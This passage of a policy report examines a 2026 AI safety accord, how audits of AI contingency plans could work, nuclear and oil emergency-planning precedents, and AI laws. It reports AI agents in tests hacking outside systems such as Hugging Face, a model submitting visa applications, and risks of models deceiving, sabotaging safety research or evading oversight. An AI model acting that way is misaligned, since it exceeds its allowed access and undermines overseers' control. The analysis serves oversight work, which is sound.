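- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults fixed
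- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running and checking the controls, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

This already improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which gave nobody the job of checking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment, and these incidents are the obvious origin of the words about hacking. Because the internal controls must cover training as well as deployment, they arguably extend to the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

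The board committee may matter more than it seems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that answers only to executives can do little once they dismiss a warning. A board committee gives the team and the auditor someone else to warn, though its members must still be willing to overrule the executives.

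The accord covers contingency planning only by implication. Companies must resolve issues promptly, but none of the four layers mentions an emergency plan, a rollback or a drill. An auditor could reasonably treat such a plan as one of the controls, but a company could just as easily leave it out of the auditor's contract.

### What the December deadlines settle

The accord names no penalty and no enforcer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told journalists it was "very hard" to have somebody get into models this complex. That remark is hard to reconcile with the accord's requirement for an external auditor. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies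 that deceive consumers and might in principle treat a broken safety promise as deception.

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning may influence developers, since they want the government's goodwill, but it does not specify any consequences for ignoring it.

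On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

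The table applies the five questions from the first section to the accord.

| Question | Accord in September | Added in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly must happen? | Four layers of controls and checks | A roadmap, then minimum standards | What the standards must contain, and whether they cover emergency plans |
| Who must do it? | The six signatories | No change | Whether other developers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, will join |
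| By when? | No date | 31 December and 31 January | When an audit must be finished, and how often to repeat it |
| Who can check? | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its own board | No new checker, though outsiders can ask about the dates | Who else sees the audit |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Whether anything would follow |

The dates are an improvement because they make some breaches easy to catch. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask six companies to name their auditors. The promise about the board meeting is harder to check. The companies promised only to aim to convene the committee, so one that tried and failed would still have kept its promise.

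The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have their own minimum standards for the auditors to apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire a firm in December and not receive its first report until 2028. The report would go to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to show it to the government or the public.

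### Auditing a contingency plan

The accord does not define an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding definition, in which auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

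An auditor of a contingency plan would start by reading it and checking that it is complete and matches the company's public statements. This takes little effort and identifies companies that have no plan. It would not have revealed much about OpenAI, which had a plan before the break-ins of July 2026.

The auditor would then ask for records, such as the log of the last rollback test and the history of recent alerts. Tracing how staff handled a random sample of alerts would reveal more than rereading the plan. An auditor who traced OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have found that staff had explained it correctly and let the test continue.

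Interviews show whether people know the plan. The auditor could separately ask a night-shift engineer and the incident commander whether they would stop a hacking test if its agents had reached the internet. If the two give different answers, or the engineer has to ask who decides, the people who must carry out the plan don't know it well enough.

Finally, the auditor would choose a date and a model, watch a live rollback, and time it from the trigger until no server is running the withdrawn version. At least one test should involve a model that only employees use, since OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last running version of its prototype.

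One successful rollback is weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails one time in five will still pass a single test 80 per cent of the time and three tests in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The chance of it passing every test drops below 5 per cent only at 14 tests. Nobody will run 14 live rollbacks for an auditor, so the auditor also needs to understand why the procedure works and what could break it.

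Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels they assume less, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

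An audit of an emergency plan that included records, interviews and a live test would probably fit level 2 best. The company could still deceive the auditor, for instance by quietly putting its best engineers on the night shift before the visit. But the accord doesn't specify a level, so one signatory could commission a week of reading and another a six-month investigation, and both would have hired an external auditor.

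Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, and return after a major release or a serious incident. The departure of the incident commander would be another good reason to re-audit an emergency plan.

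The paper suggests giving the full audit report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Limiting access is sensible for an emergency plan, because an attacker could use details of what does and doesn't trigger a shutdown. But a public summary could safely state what the auditor examined, at what level of assurance, and whether the rollback worked.

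### When the audited company pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that writes a harsh report risks losing next year's contract, while one that overlooks a fault suffers only if an accident later exposes it. The auditor's incentives are therefore similar to those of a company whose promises nobody checks.

Choosing among auditors makes this worse. Suppose a company's plan has a serious fault and any competent auditor has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. A company that hires one auditor has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If it tries three and shows its board only the best result, the chance rises to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³), even if all three are honest. The numbers are invented and assume the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, but the effect they illustrate is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of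 engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

The company can also influence the result by choosing what the review covers, as when OpenAI asked the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack to look at a single week. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She also complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but a reader can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

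Few firms are both expert and independent enough to do the checking. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that Irregular, the contractor involved in Anthropic's break-ins, had also misconfigured a test in which a Meta model broke into another company's systems. A firm in that position could not credibly audit test environments it had supplied. Ruling out such firms is right, but it excludes some of the people who know these systems best.

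Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between AI companies and audit firms observe a waiting period. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as a common fund that developers pay into, with a separate body appointing the auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and could expect more work under this system, though several of the safeguards would also constrain them.

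### A standards body for the industry

A shared body could choose the auditors and write the standards instead of leaving both to each company. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

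FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most firms that deal in shares with the public to belong. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. If an AI body without such a law expelled a developer, the developer could keep releasing models, so the comparison with FINRA overstates how much power a voluntary body would have.

By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht cites CNN's report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks, which began before that month's public argument about slowing down. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and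 security standards.

Developers could also test one another. Elon Musk suggested in September that the main American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones let rivals evaluate their models before release. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Rivals have expertise that many auditors lack, and no wish to flatter a competitor, but they might go easy on each other if each expects to be tested next. They are also poorly suited to checking emergency plans, because no company will want a competitor to inspect its duty roster and alert history.

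Most of these proposals concern testing models before release, so a standards body could pass a model in good faith and never learn that its developer had no way to withdraw it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what testers find. The accord partly meets the last of these demands, since the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company decides when a problem is fixed.

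### The unpublished review framework

The government also has a way to examine models itself. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a review process for the most capable systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting framework at the White House, which decided not to publish it.

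Outsiders know about the accord mainly from people familiar with the meeting. According to Nolan, a developer can hand over a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies will review it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out models with published weights, which developers cannot recall after release.

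During the 30-day review, the models would reportedly stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use. That would reduce the risk of an accident inside the company in that period, which may address a weakness in other schemes. But the reported terms don't cover what the company would do if a model failed after release.

Critics attacked the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The process cannot block a release, so Thierer's phrase is too strong, but companies may not feel entirely free to decline. In the same month as Trump's order, the Commerce Department used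 different powers to restrict Anthropic's new models.

The accord's text is public, but any audits it produces may be private. Under the August framework, the rules are private as well. A developer could satisfy both without outsiders learning what anyone had tested.

### Does the accord speed up legislation or delay it?

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. If the companies meet the December deadline, all six will have external auditors within 93 days of signing, while the audit requirement in Illinois starts only in January 2028. Congress has not agreed on any federal rules. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report, and that consensus was "elusive".

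A voluntary system can also adapt as people learn what works. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord allows for the measures to become law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". If auditors spend 2027 working out how to test an emergency plan, legislators can then write a better requirement than they could now.

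Critics fear that no further measures will follow the accord. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions. The older research on firms that regulate themselves to forestall a law supports this fear.

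The accord has not yet ended the demand for a law, even among AI companies. Two weeks before signing, OpenAI had backed a House bill that would require outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, went further in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside internal and third-party testing. A company gives up little by endorsing a law that has not passed, so these endorsements are only modest evidence against the critics.

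The supporters' argument depends on lawmakers learning from what the auditors find. As written, the accord sends those findings to a committee of each company's own board. If the findings go no further, Congress will know that six companies hired auditors but not whether any of them could withdraw a model in an emergency.

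## What enforced contingency planning looks like in nuclear power and oil

By 2010, the US government required both nuclear operators and deepwater oil companies to submit emergency plans before they could start work. Nuclear operators also had to rehearse their plans in front of federal inspectors. In oil, the government approved a plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses as local wildlife, though none live there, and included a dead man in its list of experts to call.

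### A reactor licence that depends on the plan

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The next year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made emergency planning a licence condition. Utilities needed acceptable plans to open new reactors and to keep existing ones running. If the NRC found serious deficiencies at a working reactor, the operator had four months to correct them. If the operator failed to do so, the NRC would quickly decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action.

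The current rule, eCFR's *Emergency plans*, forbids a first operating licence unless the NRC finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken". The NRC judges the operator's plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges the plans of the state and local governments that would have to warn or evacuate residents. All these plans must meet 16 standards. For example, the operator must always have enough staff on duty to begin the response, and must correct any deficiencies that exercises reveal. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves the content of the plan to the AI developer.

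Two emergency planning zones determine who has to prepare. Within about 10 miles of a nuclear plant, officials plan to shelter or evacuate people threatened by a radioactive plume. Within about 50 miles, they plan to keep people from eating contaminated food.

The rules also set time limits. *Appendix E to Part 50*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives staff 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that conditions have crossed a preset level. They must be able to notify state and local governments within another 15 minutes, and the public warning system should then take about 15 more. Residents could hear a warning within 45 minutes of the first reading if officials decide at once. Operators may not treat the first 15 minutes as a "grace period" for fixing the fault to avoid declaring an emergency. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for severe alerts is similar, though it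 lets staff carry on if they can show that the alert is false.

State and local governments have to agree to an operator's first set of trigger levels, and the NRC has to approve it. The operator needs a licence amendment to replace the whole scheme. Anthropic, by contrast, can replace its thresholds on the day it publishes new ones.

The rules also require operators to keep their plans up to date. Each operator estimates how long an evacuation would take and checks the local population every year. If population growth adds 25 per cent or 30 minutes to the longest estimate, whichever is less, the operator must redo the estimates. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to expire in much the same way.

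### Exercises and what follows a failure

Before a new nuclear plant may run at full power, the operator must hold a full exercise with the surrounding state and local governments. They repeat it every two years, with smaller drills in between, and some communication links must be tested every month. FEMA wrote in the Federal Register (1998) that its confirmation of preparedness at each site rested primarily on the results of these exercises.

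Operators send each scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. Over eight years, they must vary the scenarios and include an armed attack, an emergency that escalates rapidly, and an event with little or no release of radiation, in which the public needs no protection. This last scenario is a useful idea for AI companies, because it can show whether staff overreact. The rules also prohibit scenarios that teach participants to anticipate what comes next.

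If an exercise doesn't satisfy the NRC that the plan would work or that staff have kept their skills, the operator must hold a remedial exercise. State and local governments must take part enough to show that they have corrected whatever went wrong. The penalty for a poor performance is therefore usually more work, and operators who don't do it risk a shutdown.

The NRC is now loosening some of these requirements. A 2023 rule, *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (Federal Register, 2023), lets operators of small reactors use smaller emergency zones and show their readiness through performance in drills. If a zone ends at the plant's fence, no emergency planning is required outside it. According to Utility Dive, when the NRC was drafting the rule, FEMA called the claim that the rule would give the same protection as a 10-mile zone "unsupported". In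 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed offering performance-based planning and more flexible zones to every type of reactor.

Even so, outsiders had a chance to object. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments. The new emergency rules were still not final in late October, when the agency completed a different change. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that change as the first major one under the president's order to speed up reactor licensing. By contrast, xAI didn't have to give reasons or wait for comments when it replaced "would" with "may" in its framework.

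### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, 55 miles from New York City. The IEEE Spectrum article *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* reported that the project had taken 19 years and cost nearly $5 billion. The plant still had no licence to run at full power because New York State and the county refused to take part in any emergency plan.

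Officials argued that nobody could evacuate the area because Long Island has water on three sides and heavy traffic on an ordinary day (Los Angeles Times, 1988). They may well have been right, but *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House memo (Roberts, 1986), noted that the county strongly opposed the plant. The rule required a tested plan, and local governments normally take part in the test, so refusing to plan was also a way to stop the reactor.

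The NRC's regulations now allow an operator to get a licence without the local government's cooperation if it has made a sustained effort to win that cooperation and its own plan is good enough. The NRC may presume that in a real emergency officials would generally follow the operator's plan. That is a reasonable guess about what officials would try to do, but police officers who have never rehearsed a plan are unlikely to carry it out well.

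In May 1988 the state agreed to pay $1 for the plant, which had cost $5.3 billion by then. In return, LILCO could raise its rates by 5 per cent a year for three to ten years, a total increase of 16 to 63 per cent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the plant never generated any electricity, and the state spent nearly $1 billion more on decommissioning it.

Emergency planning was only part of what stopped the Shoreham nuclear plant, though people often cite it as the cause. The planning requirement delayed the plant for years, and during that time its opponents made a political settlement possible. LILCO agreed to give up the plant six weeks before the NRC licensed it. Kessel, a participant, told the Long Island Press that without the deal Shoreham would have operated commercially.

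When a licence depends on having a contingency plan, anyone whose cooperation the plan requires gains power over the licence. If an AI developer needed a named contact at a government agency before it could release a model, the agency could block the release by not appointing one. Anyone who writes such a condition should decide in advance what happens if the agency doesn't appoint a contact.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

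On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven crew members died, as the national commission that investigated the disaster told Congress (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

BP had a 582-page regional spill plan and a 52-page plan for the site. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the 2009 regional plan named Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert. The plan's list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. Several phone numbers for marine specialists were wrong.

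The federal government had approved the plan anyway. PEER, a group that represents public employees, concluded in its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* that probably no regulator had read the plan seriously.

A congressional hearing found that the problem went well beyond BP. The same small Texas subcontractor had written plans for five large oil companies, and each plan was more than 500 pages long, according to an account reposted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Three of the plans listed Lutz and four mentioned walruses. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that none of the five was adequate for a spill like BP's, Oil Change International reported.

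The companies had submitted these plans with their applications to drill. Oil regulation therefore made permission to operate depend on a plan, which the voluntary AI commitments do not do. The requirement achieved little because officials reviewed only the documents, whereas nuclear regulators also watch people try to carry out the plans.

BP's plan is most famous for wrongly listing walruses, but PEER's more serious complaint was that it contained nothing about how to deal with a deepwater blowout. A staff paper for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes how BP had to develop new containment technology while the well was leaking, and how government scientists took "a crash course in petroleum engineering". It took 87 days to stop the flow. Everyone knew about the failure at Macondo at once, and almost all the delay came from having no working way to stop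 it, whereas detection took up most of the time with the GPT-4o update.

Although a regulator can't stage a blowout as a drill, an inspector could have asked to see the equipment for capping a leaking well at that depth, and would have found none ready. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly ask for the earlier version of the model and have staff run it.

The problem with the shared subcontractor could also arise in AI, where researchers have called for standardised playbooks. These would make plans easier to compare and spare each company from starting from nothing, but any omission would end up in every company's plan. A regulator would therefore still need to test for failures that the template leaves out.

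### Plans written to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke described plans like BP's in *Mission Improbable* (1999), more than ten years before the spill. He studied plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating people after a meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. He calls them "fantasy documents". They have no chance of succeeding, but they help an organisation and the public feel that somebody is in control.

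Unlike a decoupled plan, which might work if people followed it, a fantasy document would fail even if everyone did exactly what it said.

Clarke's account suggests several signs of a fantasy document. The planners have no experience of the event, and the system is complex, with parts that affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. The organisation still presents the plan as a promise it can keep. It also aims the plan at people whose confidence it needs, which Guillén (2001) emphasises in a review of Clarke's book. BP's plan shows all of these signs, at least for a deepwater blowout.

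Some of the signs also fit honest plans. Nobody has experience of an AI system that escapes human control, so any plan for it will have the first sign and probably the second, though the planning can still have value. The third sign is more useful because it concerns how confident the developer is. If a developer writes "we have tested the rollback but don't know whether we could contain a stolen model", readers know which part of the plan to rely on. A developer that claims to be ready for both, without evidence, is asking for the kind of trust that Clarke warns about.

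Clarke's list of fantasies includes nuclear evacuation, so he would not accept the nuclear system as a simple success. The exercise rules partly support his view. A full exercise tests as much of the plan as is reasonably achievable "without mandatory public participation", so residents can stay at home. Enforcement therefore makes officials show that they can make a decision and send out a warning, but it leaves the evacuation itself, the hardest part of the plan, untested. Planners calculate whether the roads could cope.

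Reviews after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that organisations often produce them to prove that they have "done something", and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned anything. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack is better in at least one respect, because an outsider with access to the records could check whether staff met the new time limit at the next severe alert.

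### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its leaders later told the NRC that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". INPO's evaluation teams include staff from other utilities, who know how a plant should run and have less reason than a consultant to soften their criticism. A nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does".

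INPO has a good reputation, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since, but it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The NRC was also tightening its own rules in the same years.

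INPO has no legal authority over utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) pointed out, but slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list several ways it can put pressure on them. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium or reduce its cover. INPO can take a problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to changes of leadership or a shutdown. Some members resisted during the first five years, but INPO gained authority after a review by senior executives.

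The utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. They also had a financial reason, because a federal law called Price-Anderson makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks INPO is a much better inspector and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But the NRC could still close a plant that INPO failed to improve. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed the results of self-regulation in a presentation and wrote that it is "not perfect and not sufficient".

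In 2010 the oil spill commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

Several reactor startups are now balking at joining INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. INPO's Jeff Place says the organization has had little communication with some new vendors, many of which are developing very small reactors (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). A voluntary body for AI would probably face this problem much sooner, because new AI developers appear more often than new reactor companies.

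### What carries over to AI

Much of the nuclear system would work for AI with modest changes. The table lists possible AI versions, but no American regulator now requires frontier developers to adopt any of them.

| Nuclear practice | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency within 15 minutes of a preset reading | Pause a model or test within a fixed time of a preset alert | Nobody knows all the readings that matter |
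| Full exercise before the first licence, then every two years | Live rollback before the first release, then at least once a year | Models and staff change quickly |
| Varied scenarios over eight years | Scenarios that include a bad update, a stolen model and a false alarm | The next failure may be a new kind |
| Remedial exercise after a failure | A repeat test, with new releases on hold until the company passes | Somebody needs the power to hold them |
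| Outside approval for new trigger levels | Outside approval for weaker thresholds | Some thresholds are mistaken and need fast correction |

The first difficulty is the most serious. Reactor operators can't foresee every fault, but they know that most of the dangerous ones end in a release of radiation, which instruments can measure. AI failures have no such common result. A model that flatters users, a stolen model and a break-in at another company would each be detected in different ways, if at all. AI drills therefore need to include some surprises, and passing them should count for less than passing a nuclear exercise.

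A reactor also stays in one place, and the danger from its radiation generally falls with distance, so the 10-mile zone makes sense. A copied model can run in any country, and drills at the developer's offices won't prepare the people there. The nuclear system therefore transfers best to hosted models.

AI also changes too quickly for the nuclear exercise schedule. A developer that releases an update every six weeks would put out about 17 versions between one biennial exercise and the next, and the eight-year scenario cycle is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Running a full exercise for every version would be impractical and probably unnecessary, because the same people usually withdraw each version with the same tools. A regulator could test those people and tools once or twice a year and require a short check that each new version can be replaced.

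In one respect, contingency plans are easier to test for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear exercises have to leave out the evacuation itself, because nobody can evacuate a county for practice. An AI exercise could test the equivalent step, since a developer can withdraw a real model from a small share of its users and measure how long it takes.

INPO would be harder to copy. AI companies compete for the same customers, and one company's failure may send business to its rivals. A failure can also hurt those rivals, as when the July break-ins led to demands for rules on all AI companies. But the companies have no common insurance pool that makes each one pay for the others' accidents, and no regulator that can close them down if their own inspectors fail.

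## What AI laws require, and whether they should require more

The NRC decides what a reactor's emergency plan must contain and watches staff carry it out. American AI laws mostly let developers decide what their plans contain, then require them to follow those plans. California, New York and Illinois had such laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union prescribes more of the content, and China has planned mainly for the government's own response.

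### Who must do what, and by when

The table compares two of the state laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those above a revenue limit | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
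| What they must write | A public framework on ten topics, including critical safety incidents | A public framework on similar topics | A framework for severe risks, which goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | The Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
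| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025), so EU law covers more models. The states focus instead on companies with high revenue. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power but later amended its law to use revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California still requires a small company that trains a very powerful model to publish a basic report on it, but the penalty clause names only large developers (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

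The EU and California laws differ far more in their penalties than in their duties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million. The EU fine would equal about 11 days of sales, so it could change a decision that a $1 million fine would not.

California gives companies 15 days to report an ordinary incident, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. These deadlines apply only if the event counts as an incident. Late in the passage of California's bill, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly. The theft of a model's weights therefore doesn't count there until somebody is hurt.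 The EU's Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in one of the year's most serious AI failures. Because nobody was injured, the break-in may not have been a reportable incident in California, unless it qualified as a model dangerously deceiving its developer.

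California does better on models that only employees use. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. These provisions are useful because the failures of July 2026 began in internal tests. But officials learn only what the company has assessed, and OpenAI's assessments might not have included a message board that its leaders didn't know about.

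Outsiders will learn even less, because California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

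The EU's rules come closest to requiring a company to withdraw a model. Signatories of the Code promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. The Act also lets the Commission demand a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code's provisions on serious incidents deal mostly with tracking and reporting them. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it had to show its compliance with the Act in some other way.

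China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security incidents among the emergencies that the state prepares for. The plan is mainly for officials and does not replace the duties that SB 53 places on developers. But it does address who in government acts after a company reports a failure, which the American laws largely leave open. An AI emergency requires planning by both government and developers, because a ministry can't roll back a model on a company's servers, and even after the company does so, somebody still has to warn hospitals or banks.

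### When a company's own words become enforceable

The most important requirement in SB 53 is that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. The Attorney General can therefore sue a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, even if no other law requires what the developer promised.

The first public dispute over this mechanism began within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised companies over their Seoul promises, argued that at that level OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research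 or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

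OpenAI's position is weaker on the facts than it sounds, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. It therefore exempted the model based on something it could not measure well. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI wrote it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

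If OpenAI has misread its own promise, it could owe a fine even if the mistake was sincere. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover the separate penalty for failing to comply with one's own framework. The size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

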